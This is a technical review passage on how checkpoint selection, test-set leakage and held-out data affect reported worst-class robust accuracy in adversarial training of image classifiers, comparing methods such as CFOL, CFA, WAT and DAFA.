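Pethick and colleagues chose hyperparameters by worst-class robust accuracy, and their results show the same effect. If they had chosen by average robust accuracy, CFOL would have scored 27.0% on the worst class instead of 32.0%, and LCVaR 17.6% instead of 24.4%. FOL's score would not have changed. LCVaR would then have been 6 points below standard training instead of slightly above it. The true effect of the criterion is probably somewhat smaller, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be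 too high.

Averaging over the weakest 20% of classes is a compromise for datasets with many classes. Wei and colleagues reported this average for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 50 test images each, because the worst class scored extremely low. The weakest 40 classes together have 2,000 images, so at 5% accuracy the standard error is about 0.5 points, compared with 3.1 points for one class. However, the network can fail completely on one of the 40 classes without changing their average much.

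### Averaging only the checkpoints above a threshold

A researcher can also average the weights of many checkpoints instead of keeping one. CFA does this, but includes only checkpoints whose worst-class robust accuracy is at least 20% on a held-out set containing 2% of each class's training images.

To isolate the filter's effect, Wei and colleagues compared it with ordinary weight averaging. They also tested FAT, an adversarial training method that adapts the attack's strength to each image. The figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

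| Method | Average, all checkpoints | Average, filtered | Worst class, all checkpoints | Worst class, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.6% | 49.3% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| TRADES | 49.7% | 49.4% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| FAT | 48.6% | 48.5% | 18.3% | 19.9% |

The filter added 0.9 to 1.8 points on the worst class and lowered the average by at most 0.3 points. In the CFOL comparison, stopping standard training on the worst class gave a larger worst-class gain, but lowered the average more for each point gained. Averaging may help because it combines networks that favour cats with networks that favour dogs, so the boundary between the two classes should end up somewhere in the middle.

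With 100 held-out images per class, a checkpoint whose worst class has a true accuracy of 23.5% would miss the 20% threshold about 17% of the time through sampling error alone, and one at 16% would pass about as often. Averaging reduces the effect of these errors because each checkpoint makes up at most 15% of the averaged network when it is added. The filter also tests each checkpoint separately, so it does not guarantee that the averaged network reaches 20% on its worst class.

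The right threshold depends on the dataset and the attack. Standard training scored 20.1% on the worst class under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint. A threshold of 20% under that attack would exclude many of the best checkpoints, but it is much easier to pass under a short PGD attack. On CIFAR-100, where the worst class often scores between 0% and 4%, no checkpoint would pass, and the averaged weights would never change from their starting values. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem on Tiny-ImageNet by applying the threshold to the weakest 20% of classes.

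The filter also does not remove the need to choose a final checkpoint. Wei and colleagues chose theirs by the sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy, and they do not say which images they used to make the choice.

### Do the theoretical guarantees cover the chosen checkpoint?

WAT and CFOL both come with theorems about the worst class, but the choice of stopping rule still matters because these theorems do not limit the worst-class error of the network that a researcher keeps. To see why they do not, suppose training produces two checkpoints with the following robust accuracies on two classes.

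| | Cats | Dogs | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Checkpoint B | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Best checkpoint for each class | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean of the two checkpoints | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Worst-class robust accuracy is 20% whichever checkpoint the researcher keeps. WAT's main theorem concerns the third row, and CFOL's concerns the fourth.

Li and Liu's theorem runs as follows. Let $\ell_{k,t}$ be the held-out loss on class $k$ after epoch $t$, with $k=0$ standing for all classes together. In each epoch, WAT gives these losses weights that add up to 1. Let $A$ be the weighted loss, averaged over all $T$ epochs. Under certain assumptions,

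$$\max_k \min_t \ell_{k,t} \le A + \frac{\log(K+1)}{\eta T},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\eta$ the class-weight step size. On the left, the minimum over epochs comes first, so each class may use its own best epoch. The loss of the best single checkpoint is $\min_t \max_k \ell_{k,t}$, which is never lower and can be much higher. Taking the share of misclassified images as the loss, the left side is 40% in the example, while both checkpoints have a worst-class loss of 80%.

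The printed algorithm has the same problem. Its output formula finds each class's lowest loss across all checkpoints, then picks the class where that loss is highest. One could read this as an instruction to keep the best checkpoint for that class, but that checkpoint may do badly on another class, as A does on dogs. Li and Liu write that they performed model selection for every method, but they don't say which figure they used to select.

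The bound is also loose. With ten classes, 100 epochs and $\eta = 0.1$, as in WAT's main experiments, the last term is 0.24 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. WAT's actual loss comes from TRADES and has no upper limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

The proof also shows that for every class, the average loss over all epochs, multiplied by $1-\eta$, is at most the right side of the inequality. This bound is more useful than the final result because it would apply to a system that picks one of the $T$ checkpoints at random for each new image. In the example, such a system would have a robust accuracy of 40% on both classes, twice the worst-class accuracy of either checkpoint alone.

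The theorem for CFOL also concerns an average over checkpoints. Pethick and colleagues draw $n$ checkpoints at random from the whole run, average their errors on each class and bound the highest of these averages. The errors are those on the training images, so the theorem does not account for robust overfitting. With $k$ classes and a failure probability of $\delta$, the bound includes the terms

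$$\frac{6C}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is now the number of training steps and $C$ is an upper limit on the number of mistakes during training. For one checkpoint, ten classes and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 3.5, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 1,200 checkpoints. The first term exceeds 1 as soon as the network misclassifies more than a sixth of the perturbed images it trains on. On CIFAR-10, where about half of the test images fail under attack even at the end of training, the bound is therefore almost certainly uninformative.

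Pethick and colleagues acknowledge that practice departs from the theory. The class-weight step size that worked best was smaller than the theorem prescribes. They take this as a sign that the theorem's assumption about $C$ does not hold for every possible sequence of classes. If half of the roughly ten million image draws in a 200-epoch run are mistakes, the formula gives a step size of about $10^{-4}$, about fifty times the value they used. They also report that one network is enough in practice, which their experiments support but the theorem does not.

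A second theorem by Li and Liu does apply to whichever checkpoint a researcher keeps, because it holds for all networks of a given type at once. It bounds a network's worst-class loss on new images by its worst-class loss on the training images, plus a term for how flexible this type of network is and a term for sample size. With 4,700 training images per class and losses between 0 and 1, the sample-size term is about 0.06. (The proof applies a bound for one class to all ten at once, which strictly requires a term of about 0.08.) The main problem is the flexibility term, which must be large for networks that overfit. Such a network can have a low training loss and a high loss on new images, and only this term can make up the difference.

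The second theorem holds for every network of the given type, so it covers standard adversarial training too, although Li and Liu remark that it applies only to methods that optimise the worst class. WAT may achieve a lower worst-class loss on the training images, which would lower its bound, but the theorem itself gives WAT no advantage.

Held-out images give a more direct guarantee for the chosen checkpoint. With 300 held-out images per class, ten classes and 100 checkpoints, a standard inequality ensures with 95% probability that all 1,000 class accuracies are within about 13 points of their true values. This bound is imprecise, but it covers whichever checkpoint the stopping rule selects. It holds only if the held-out images played no part in training. WAT doesn't meet this condition because it sets its class weights after every epoch from the losses on its 300 held-out images per class.

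### Tuning for the worst group without attacks

Research on group robustness without adversarial attacks has compared the two criteria more directly. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method, JTT, that trains one network for a limited number of epochs, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first misclassified appear more often. Training requires no group labels, but the researchers choose hyperparameters using a small validation set that has them.

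The JTT experiments use photographs in which a misleading feature usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The hardest group, waterbirds on land, makes up only about 1% of the training images. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the hardest group is blond men. The experiments also include two other methods that emphasise hard examples without using group labels in training. CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure trains two networks together, using the first one's mistakes to guide the second.

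| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images. Ordinary training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when Liu and colleagues tuned it on the worst group. All three special methods fall below these figures when tuned on the average, so the tuning criterion matters more here than the training method. According to Liu and colleagues, tuning on the average usually led to more training epochs and weaker regularisation, so part of the difference comes from stopping too late.

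The effect is probably smaller for balanced classes under attack. If only 1% of the validation images come from the hardest group, misclassifying all of them lowers the average by at most 1 point. On CIFAR-10, each class makes up a tenth of the average, so tuning on the average protects the weakest class at least somewhat. In the CFOL comparison, changing the stopping rule made a difference of up to 5 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 14 to 53 points here.

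Liu and colleagues also reduced the size of the validation set. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 86.7% with the full set and 86.9% with a tenth of it, which was 119 images. With a twentieth, or about 60 images across all four groups, it dropped to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set still had 993 images, and accuracy did not drop. (The caption of the original table places the drop on CelebA, but the drop is in the Waterbirds figures.) A small validation set can therefore be enough to avoid very poor hyperparameters, which can lower accuracy by tens of points, but choosing between checkpoints a few points apart takes more data.

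In a study from March 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for conditions where tuning on the worst group fails. They simulated a prediction task with overlapping groups, designed so that improving the total loss would harm the smallest group. With 26,000 training points, tuning on the worst group gave the lower worst-group loss, and tuning on the total loss gave the lower total loss. With 260, tuning on the worst group became unreliable. For Sleeping Expert, a method that makes random choices, it led to a higher worst-group loss than tuning on the total loss did. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning on the measure that matters when there is enough validation data, and on the total loss when there is not.

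This advice only partly applies to adversarial training. The average is a useful substitute when it rises and falls with the worst group, for example when some hyperparameters make the whole network worse. It also has much less sampling error, which can make it the better guide on a small held-out set. Near the peak of a single run, however, the average stays nearly constant across checkpoints while worst-class accuracy still varies, so even a noisy measurement of the worst class can be more informative.

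This helps more when the held-out set is larger. Suppose 20 checkpoints have true worst-class accuracies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same class is always the worst, and any two checkpoints disagree on 20% of that class's images. With 100 held-out images in that class, as in CFA, the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy would appear about 8 points better than the typical checkpoint but would be only about 4 points better on new images. With 1,000 held-out images, the apparent gain would be about 6 points and the real one about 5.

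## What goes wrong when choices are made on the test set or on a set balanced like it?

Researchers can choose a checkpoint or setting using the test images, other images with the same class proportions, or images held out from the training data. Each option reveals different information about the test set.

| Images used for the choice | What the researcher learns about the test | Effect on the reported accuracy |
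|---|---|---|
| The test images | Which networks do well on exactly these images | Too high on average |
| New images, balanced like the test set | How common each class is in the test | Correct on average for the chosen network, but the choice may need labels that a user would not have |
| Images held out from the training data | Nothing that the training data do not show | Correct on average for the chosen network, but rare classes may have too few images for a good choice |

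CIFAR-10's training and test sets each contain equal numbers of images from every class, so a random sample of the training images is also roughly balanced. A balanced held-out set provides extra information only when the training set is imbalanced.

### Stopping on the test images

Rice and colleagues warn that early stopping on the test set leaks information about it. To measure the effect, they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training images held out. The checkpoint that did best on the test set had an average robust accuracy of 53.3%, and the one they chose on the held-out images had 53.1%, a difference of 20 of the 10,000 test images. (The paper gives these accuracies as robust errors of 46.7% and 46.9%.)

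Leakage, which here means favoring checkpoints that do well on the test images by luck, probably accounts for only part of these 0.2 points. Using 10,000 images also identifies a good checkpoint more reliably than using 1,000, so the checkpoint with the best test result may really be slightly better.

Rice and colleagues concluded that picking the best checkpoint does not seem to overfit the test set much, and cited similar evidence from ordinary training. Recht and colleagues (2018) had built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images and tested existing classifiers on it without attacks. Accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower than on the old test set. If years of choices on the old test set had caused the drop, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most. They lost less than older models, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences between the old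 and new images.

All of this evidence concerns average accuracy. Each class has only a tenth of the test images, so its sampling error is about three times as large, and a leak of 0.2 points on the average would correspond to roughly 0.6 points on one class. Checkpoints may also disagree more often on a hard class, so a lucky choice of checkpoint could raise its score more. Cats are the weakest class in most CIFAR-10 models, so researchers who compete on worst-class accuracy are repeatedly comparing results on much the same 1,000 images.

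A new test set the size of the one Recht and colleagues built would be too small to settle the matter. It would have about 200 images per class, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points for a class with 25% accuracy. Reducing that to half a point would take 7,500 images of the class.

The leak also depends on the selection criterion. Suppose a researcher stops on average robust accuracy. Let $e_k$ be the sampling error on class $k$ and $\bar e$ the error on the average over $K$ classes. If the class errors are independent and have the same variance $s^2$, then each extra point of luck on the average comes with an expected

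$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e_k, \bar e)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)} = \frac{s^2/K}{s^2/K} = 1$$

point of luck on class $k$. A leak of 0.2 points on the average therefore raises the worst class by only about 0.2 points too. Stopping on worst-class accuracy is riskier because it rewards luck on the weakest class directly.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the true worst-class accuracies of 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points. The checkpoint that does best on the 1,000 test images of the worst class would appear 5.9 points better than a typical one but would really be 5.3 points better, so the leak inflates its score by 0.6 points. A checkpoint chosen on 100 held-out images would really be only 3.9 points better than a typical one.

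In this example, repeating the comparison by Rice and colleagues for the worst class would show a gap of 2 points. Most of that gap would arise because selecting with 1,000 images yields a better checkpoint than selecting with 100, not because of leakage. Separating the two effects requires testing both checkpoints on a third set of images.

### Comparisons with published networks

When researchers compare their method with a published network, that network often depends on a choice made on the test set. According to Rice and colleagues, the best published result for TRADES relies heavily on such a choice. When they showed that standard adversarial training could match TRADES, they too picked the checkpoint on the test set.

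Pethick and colleagues also used the test set to decide when to stop training a large network, a WideResNet-34-10, with CFOL. They did this because the developers of the published networks had done so.

| Network | Average robust accuracy | Weakest two classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9% | 34.5% | 28.1% |
| Standard, ResNet-50 | 54.9% | 30.7% | 25.9% |
| CFOL, WideResNet-34-10 | 55.2% | 35.8% | 32.8% |

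Even if checkpoints are chosen on the test set in the same way for every method, a method gains more if it has more checkpoints to choose from or if its accuracy fluctuates more between them. But if Pethick and colleagues chose when to stop by average accuracy here, as they did in their main experiments, the leak probably raised worst-class accuracy by a few tenths of a point, much less than CFOL's leads of 4.7 and 6.9 points.

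Other differences between the networks matter more. Each row describes a single network, and the one with standard training has a different architecture. For CFOL, Pethick and colleagues also set the mixing parameter to 0.8 instead of their usual 0.5, without giving a reason or reporting other values for this architecture.

The comparison with their small ResNet-18 is safer because they used held-out images to decide when to stop training it. CFOL still reached 32.0% on the worst class, more than either of the large published networks. Any leak from early stopping would have helped the published networks, so it cannot explain CFOL's lead. Tuning CFOL's own settings is a separate problem.

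### Which images decided the tuning?

Pethick and colleagues chose the settings of CFOL, LCVaR and FOL by worst-class robust accuracy. In their table of the trials, the figures for the chosen settings exactly match the test results in the main comparison, so the table lists test accuracies. They may have chosen the settings on the test set, or they may have chosen them on held-out images and reported the test accuracy of every setting afterwards.

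For CFOL, LCVaR and FOL alike, the chosen setting is the one with the highest worst-class accuracy on the test set. This would be unsurprising if the held-out set were large, because a network that does well on one large sample of a class usually does well on another. With only 100 held-out images per class, it would be a mild coincidence, because the standard error of a class's accuracy would be more than 4 points, while the second-best settings of CFOL and FOL trail by only about 2. The paper, published by Pethick and colleagues in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, does not give the size of its held-out set, so it is unclear which case applies.

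The complete set of trials is more informative than the chosen settings alone:

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest worst-class accuracy | Mean | Highest, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFOL | 4 | 27.0% | 29.4% | 32.0% |
| LCVaR | 5 | 12.5% | 17.9% | 24.4% |
| FOL | 4 | 15.6% | 20.8% | 23.7% |
| Standard | 1 | 23.5% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

All four CFOL settings beat standard adversarial training, so CFOL's advantage does not depend on which setting is chosen. The choice does affect the size of the advantage, which is 3.5 points for the weakest setting, 5.9 on average and 8.5 for the chosen setting.

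Four of the five LCVaR settings and three of the four FOL settings score below standard training. The published comparison includes only the one setting of each method that scores above it, by 0.9 points (nine images) for LCVaR and 0.2 points (two images) for FOL. Selection alone could produce gains this small.

Another weakness of FOL's search is that the chosen class-weight step size (which for FOL controls how much weight shifts between individual images) is the smallest of the four tried. The largest gives by far the lowest accuracy. As the step size approaches zero, FOL becomes uniform sampling, which is standard adversarial training, so the search mostly suggests using as little of FOL as possible. Pethick and colleagues did not try a smaller value, which might have done slightly better.

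Standard training had no such search. If its worst-class accuracy varies between seeds as it did in the three-seed experiment, the best of four identical runs would score about 23.3% on average. The published 23.5% is already that high, so standard training got a lucky run without a search. Trying four different settings, such as learning rates or amounts of regularisation, could have helped more than trying four seeds. Stopping on the worst class raised standard training to 28.6%, so it had room to improve.

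The three-seed results also make it less likely that selection inflated CFOL's lead. CFOL averaged 1.2 points below its published main run, but standard training averaged 2.8 points below its own, so the lead grew from 8.5 to 10.2 points. Pethick and colleagues do not say whether the three runs include the main one. If the main run is included, the other two averaged about 30.2% for CFOL and 19.3% for standard training, a lead of about 11 points. With so few runs, these averages are uncertain by several points, so a moderate selection effect remains possible.

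Choosing a hyperparameter on the test set is less harmful than choosing a checkpoint on it, provided that the researcher trains new networks afterwards. A hyperparameter retains very little information from the data used to choose it. A class-weight step size, for example, is one number and cannot encode which cat pictures are easy. New runs are a useful check because they start from different weights, so their scores don't benefit from the luck of the run that won the search. That luck still affects a checkpoint's test score, because the researcher keeps the same network that scored well.

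Pethick and colleagues also used CFOL in other experiments without retuning it. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 19.4% to 30.7%. A variant that samples all classes equally often but weights hard classes more in the network's updates reached 31.0% on the ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, CFOL raised the average of the weakest 40 classes from 4.5% to 7.4%, while the average over all 200 classes fell from 23.5% to 20.2%. A step size that only suited one lucky CIFAR-10 run would not have produced such consistent gains.

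One of their baselines uses test information directly in training. They trained a network in the standard way, measured its robust accuracy on each class of the test set, then trained a second network, sampling the low-scoring classes more often. The second network's worst-class accuracy was 21.8% or 23.3%, depending on a mixing parameter, which is no higher than the 23.5% from standard training.

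The test information had almost no influence here, so this result does not show that leakage is harmless. The sampling rule gives class $k$, with robust accuracy $R_k$, a weight proportional to $e^{-R_k}$, then mixes these weights with equal sampling. If the accuracies are entered as fractions rather than percentages, the worst class makes up about 11.5% of the draws in the stronger version, compared with 10% under equal sampling. CFOL can raise a class's share to as much as 55%. Because the second run barely differs from the first, the baseline is also a poor test of whether training twice can protect the weakest class.

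### Rare classes in training, equal classes in the test

Many real datasets have a few common classes and many rare ones, which researchers call a long-tailed distribution. Pethick and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by keeping 5,000 training images of the most common class and 500 of the rarest. They left the test set unchanged, with 1,000 images of every class, and used it for early stopping.

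CFOL takes half of its draws from a fixed distribution over classes and half from a distribution that it learns. When classes differ in size, the fixed distribution and the starting point of the learned one can each weight all classes equally or by their share of the training data. The experiment compared three combinations.

| Method | Learned half starts from | Fixed half follows | Average robust accuracy | Weakest two classes | Worst class |
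|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 40.7% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| CFOL | Equal classes | Equal classes | 39.9% | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| CFOL | Training proportions | Equal classes | 41.0% | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| CFOL | Training proportions | Training proportions | 39.9% | 26.3% | 25.9% |

On the worst class, two versions of CFOL classify only eight and ten more images correctly than standard training. The third classifies 45 more correctly, but it is the best of three single runs, and CFOL's worst-class accuracy varies by several points between seeds. The version that uses training proportions for one half and the version that uses them for both halves have the same average accuracy on the weakest two classes, and differ only in how evenly they divide it between the two classes.

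The average of the two weakest classes supports CFOL more consistently, since all three versions improve it by 3.5 to 4.3 points. All three also raise the lowest clean accuracy, from 54.1% to between 60.0% and 67.3%.

It is unclear why CFOL might do best with training proportions. One possible reason is that drawing all classes equally often repeats each image of the rarest class ten times as often as each image of the most common one, which could lead to robust overfitting on the rarest class. The experiment does not test this.

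Unequal class sizes also affect average and worst-class robust accuracy very differently. Standard training's average robust accuracy was 10.7 points lower than on balanced CIFAR-10, but its worst-class accuracy was only 2.1 points lower. Lee and colleagues mention that Benz and colleagues compared rare classes in long-tailed data to hard classes in adversarial training. The comparison is useful, but the worst class is not always a rare one. *TAET* (2025), a study of adversarial training on long-tailed data, found that an earlier method did poorly on the rarest classes, numbered 7, 8 and 9, and also on class 3, which is cats in CIFAR-10's numbering.

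*TAET* evaluates methods by balanced accuracy and balanced robustness, which average the class accuracies with equal weight. Using these measures means assuming either that all classes are equally common or that mistakes on rare classes matter more in proportion to their rarity. Worst-class accuracy does not require this assumption, because the share of cats that a network classifies correctly does not depend on how common cats are, but class proportions still matter when researchers choose a checkpoint.

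Suppose a training set has only two classes, one with 5,000 images and one with 500, and training produces two checkpoints:

| | Common class | Rare class | Average, balanced images | Average, training proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 70% | 30% | 50.0% | 66.4% |
| Checkpoint B | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 58.6% |

Stopping on average accuracy keeps B if the held-out images are balanced and A if they have the training proportions. The same rule applied to the same networks gives a worst-class accuracy of 45% in the first case and 30% in the second. A researcher with only long-tailed data might therefore end up with A after reading a paper whose balanced test set favoured B.

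The researcher can correct the average simply by computing the accuracy of each class on the long-tailed held-out set and averaging the results with equal weights. A balanced set measures the same average but gives more precise estimates of accuracy on rare classes.

The balanced test set's effect on the CFOL comparison is hard to predict. On long-tailed held-out images, stopping on the ordinary average would favour checkpoints that do well on common classes. Standard training might lose more from this than CFOL, whose results on balanced CIFAR-10 depended less on the stopping rule. The best version's 4.5-point lead could then grow. It could also shrink if that version was lucky on the test images used for stopping.

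### What a balanced held-out set costs

In this experiment, the rarest class has 500 training images but 1,000 test images, so early stopping on the test set uses twice as many labelled images of that class as training does. Someone who had another 1,000 labelled images of a rare class would probably want to train on most of them, because adding all of them would triple the training images for that class.

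Setting aside 100 images per class from the training data instead removes 2% of the images in the most common class and 20% in the rarest. WAT holds out 300 images per class on ordinary CIFAR-10, and doing the same here would remove 60% of the rarest class. If class sizes differed by a factor of 100 instead of 10, the rarest class would have only 50 training images, too few to hold out 100.

Holding out 2% of each class, as CFA does on balanced data, takes few images from training but gives only ten held-out images of the rarest class. Suppose one checkpoint has a true accuracy of 30% on that class and another has 15%. If their results are independent, the worse checkpoint scores at least as well as the better one 29% of the time with ten images, and less than 1% of the time with 100.

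The equal-weight average is affected much less. Long-tailed datasets are commonly built by shrinking the class size by a constant factor from each class to the next. If the sizes run from 5,000 to 500, a 2% sample contains about 400 images. At 40% accuracy, the equal-weight average then has a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 2.4 points for a balanced set of the same total size. A small long-tailed held-out set can therefore be somewhat useful for choosing by the equal-weight average, even when it is nearly useless for choosing by the worst class.

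### Labels for groups that are not classes

Measuring accuracy on groups other than classes often requires extra labels. To choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land, for example, a researcher must know which held-out pictures show land. The evidence on choosing checkpoints by group accuracy comes mainly from work without adversarial attacks.

When a method is said to need no group labels, this usually means that it needs none in training. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compares several such methods on Waterbirds. JTT, which trains twice and emphasises the first network's mistakes, reached 86.6% on the worst group, against 71.0% for ordinary training. Group DRO, which uses group labels for every training image, reached 91.1%. JTT appears to get most of the benefit without the labels, but Liu and colleagues found that it loses that benefit when researchers tune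 it without group labels in the validation set.

A small labelled sample may contain very few examples of the group that matters. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) studied training sets where only some images have group labels. They gave group labels to 508 of the Waterbirds training images, about 10%, and only five of those came from the smallest group. With five images, a group's accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%. Splitting them evenly between training and model selection would leave two or three for each.

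Group DRO trained only on the labelled images reached 44% on the smallest group, while ordinary training on all images reached 60%. The method of Lokhande and colleagues also uses the unlabelled images and trains against the least favourable assignment of them to groups. It reached 65%, still far below the 83% that Group DRO reached with complete labels. Lokhande and colleagues chose hyperparameters by taking the five settings with the best overall accuracy and keeping the one that did best on the smallest group. This limits the noisy comparison to five settings, but it still requires group labels on the validation images.

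Lokhande and colleagues drew their validation images from the same distribution as the training data, which is one of the options in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from some sources, such as certain hospitals, and must then work on data from others. Choosing a model using images from the new hospital gives researchers information about its scans, even if the final test uses different ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked researchers to label results chosen this way clearly and to limit their access to the new domain. In their own experiments, they allowed only the last checkpoint for each hyperparameter setting, which rules out early stopping on the new domain.

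Their work also shows that, without an equally tuned baseline, a reader could easily mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of a method. When they tuned all methods with the same care, ordinary training did about as well as the specialised ones. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports a similar result on tissue slides from new hospitals. Ordinary training scored 70.6%, five existing methods for group robustness scored between 65.8% and 69.9%, and the two versions of the paper's own method scored 70.4% and 71.2%.

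A validation set can also reveal a change within one group. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, built tests in which the smallest group looks different than it did in training. On a dataset of coloured digits, they rotated that group's images by 90 degrees in both the validation and test sets. In the CelebA photographs, the blond men wear no glasses in training and validation, but all of them wear glasses in the test. Researchers can therefore see in advance how the test will differ for the digits, but not for CelebA.

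Besides using the validation set to choose settings, their method fits the network's internal representation to the validation images. It fits only the last layer to the training images. The validation images thus become a kind of training data, and for the digits they include rotated examples that the training set lacks. Group DRO, one of the methods they compared it with, fits none of its weights to the validation images.

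The method beat Group DRO on the worst group by 2.9 points on the digits (74.2% against 71.3%) and by 23.6 points on CelebA (82.8% against 59.2%). Advance knowledge of the change cannot explain the larger gain, because the CelebA validation set contains no blond men with glasses. Fitting the network to additional photographs of blond men may explain part of it.

Shen and colleagues also derived a bound on the worst-group error after tuning. One term shrinks with the square root of the number of validation examples in the smallest group, whatever the size of the whole validation set. Reducing that number from 100 to ten makes the term about three times as large. In another experiment, they had group labels for only 3% to 15% of the validation data. They used some of these labelled examples to learn to predict the groups of unlabelled examples and the rest to tune the method, so the smallest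 group had even fewer examples for each task.

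## Which protocol keeps a worst-class robustness claim valid?

A worst-class result is trustworthy if no earlier choice depended on the images used to compute it, and if every method compared had the same chance to do well. Published papers meet these conditions to different degrees.

### What published papers do

The table compares four methods: CFOL by Pethick and colleagues, CFA by Wei and colleagues, WAT by Li and Liu, and DAFA by Lee and colleagues.

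| Method | Images used to choose the checkpoint | Criterion | Final attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFOL | Held-out images; test images for the large network and for imbalanced data | Average robust accuracy; worst class in an appendix | PGD-20; AutoAttack on two datasets |
| CFA | Not stated | Sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
| WAT | Held-out images that also set the class weights | Held-out loss of each class, according to the algorithm | PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack |
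| DAFA | None | None; mean over the last five epochs | Adaptive Auto Attack |

Adaptive Auto Attack is a faster alternative to AutoAttack that adapts its starting points and stops attacking images that look too hard to break.

The papers also differ in how many networks were trained for each reported result. The main CFOL results come from one run per method, though a separate experiment used three seeds for CFOL and standard training. Wei and colleagues trained five networks per method and reported both the best and the last checkpoint. Lee and colleagues used three seeds. The papers give the least attention to the attack used for comparing checkpoints. Pethick and colleagues say they evaluate with PGD-20 throughout, which presumably includes the held-out images, while Wei and colleagues do not name the attack they used.

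A more recent method avoids some of these choices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, introduced FAAL, which computes new class weights for every batch of training images. Writing $\ell_c$ for the loss on class $c$ under attack and $U$ for equal weights, FAAL looks for the weights $q$ that make the total loss as high as possible without straying too far from equality:

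$$\max_q \sum_c q_c\,\ell_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(U, q) \le \tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$, FAAL is standard adversarial training. FAAL computes its weights from training images, so unlike WAT it doesn't need the held-out set. It can also fine-tune an existing robust network in only two epochs, which leaves few checkpoints to choose from. But someone still has to choose $\tau$, and the starting network is itself the result of earlier choices.

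### Averaging instead of choosing

Lee and colleagues trained their networks for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. They measured each network after each of the last five epochs and averaged over three seeds:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\;\sum_{e=106}^{110} R_{\text{worst}}(s,e).$$

Nobody picks a checkpoint here, so none can win through luck on the test images, and the method needs no held-out set for stopping.

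The mean estimates what a new run would achieve. Someone who trains a network with DAFA on CIFAR-10 and stops at a random point in the last five epochs should expect a worst-class robust accuracy of about 30.5%. The mean is the right quantity for comparing training methods, but an individual network's accuracy will usually differ from it. If the reported standard deviation of 1.0 point describes the spread between networks and the accuracies are roughly normal, about a third of networks differ from the mean by more than 1 point. The mean also doesn't show which of the 15 networks to deploy, and choosing the one with the best test score would reintroduce the selection that averaging avoids.

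Fifteen checkpoints from three runs carry less information than 15 separate runs. Suppose results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and neighbouring checkpoints within a run add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the mean is then $\sqrt{2^2/3 + 1^2/15}$, or 1.2 points. Treating the 15 checkpoints as independent would give 0.6 points.

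Papers should state what their standard deviations measure. Lee and colleagues, for example, list CFA's worst-class accuracy as 27.62% ± 0.04. With 1,000 test images, each image counts for 0.1 points, and the figure matches a single run in which four checkpoints scored 27.6% and one scored 27.7%. Three seeds could agree this closely, but Wei and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.4 points across their runs of CFA. The ±0.04 therefore probably reflects variation between neighbouring checkpoints, which weight averaging makes almost identical, and is a poor guide to how much a new seed would change the result.

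Averaging the last epochs also works only if training ends at a good time. For TRADES on a PreActResNet-18, the 110-epoch schedule gave 21.5% robust accuracy on the worst class. Wei and colleagues trained the same architecture for 200 epochs and got 21.7% at the best checkpoint and 18.5% at the last. The attacks differ, but the short schedule seems to work about as well as early stopping. Lee and colleagues took the 110-epoch schedule from earlier work, so the stopping point was set by the schedule rather than chosen for each run.

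Weight averaging is an alternative for someone who needs to deploy a single network. Lee and colleagues also tried DAFA with ordinary weight averaging on CFA's schedule. Worst-class accuracy barely changed, from 29.7% to 30.0%, but its standard deviation fell from 0.8 to 0.1 points and average robust accuracy rose from 48.4% to 50.6%. The resulting network's accuracy depends little on the exact epoch at which training ends.

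### Does the schedule decide the ranking?

Lee and colleagues ran the competing methods twice on CIFAR-10, first with each method's own schedule and then with the 110-epoch schedule.

| Method | Average, own schedule | Average, common schedule | Worst class, own schedule | Worst class, common schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | 44.7% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 26.5% |
| CFA | 50.8% | 48.3% | 27.6% | 27.0% |
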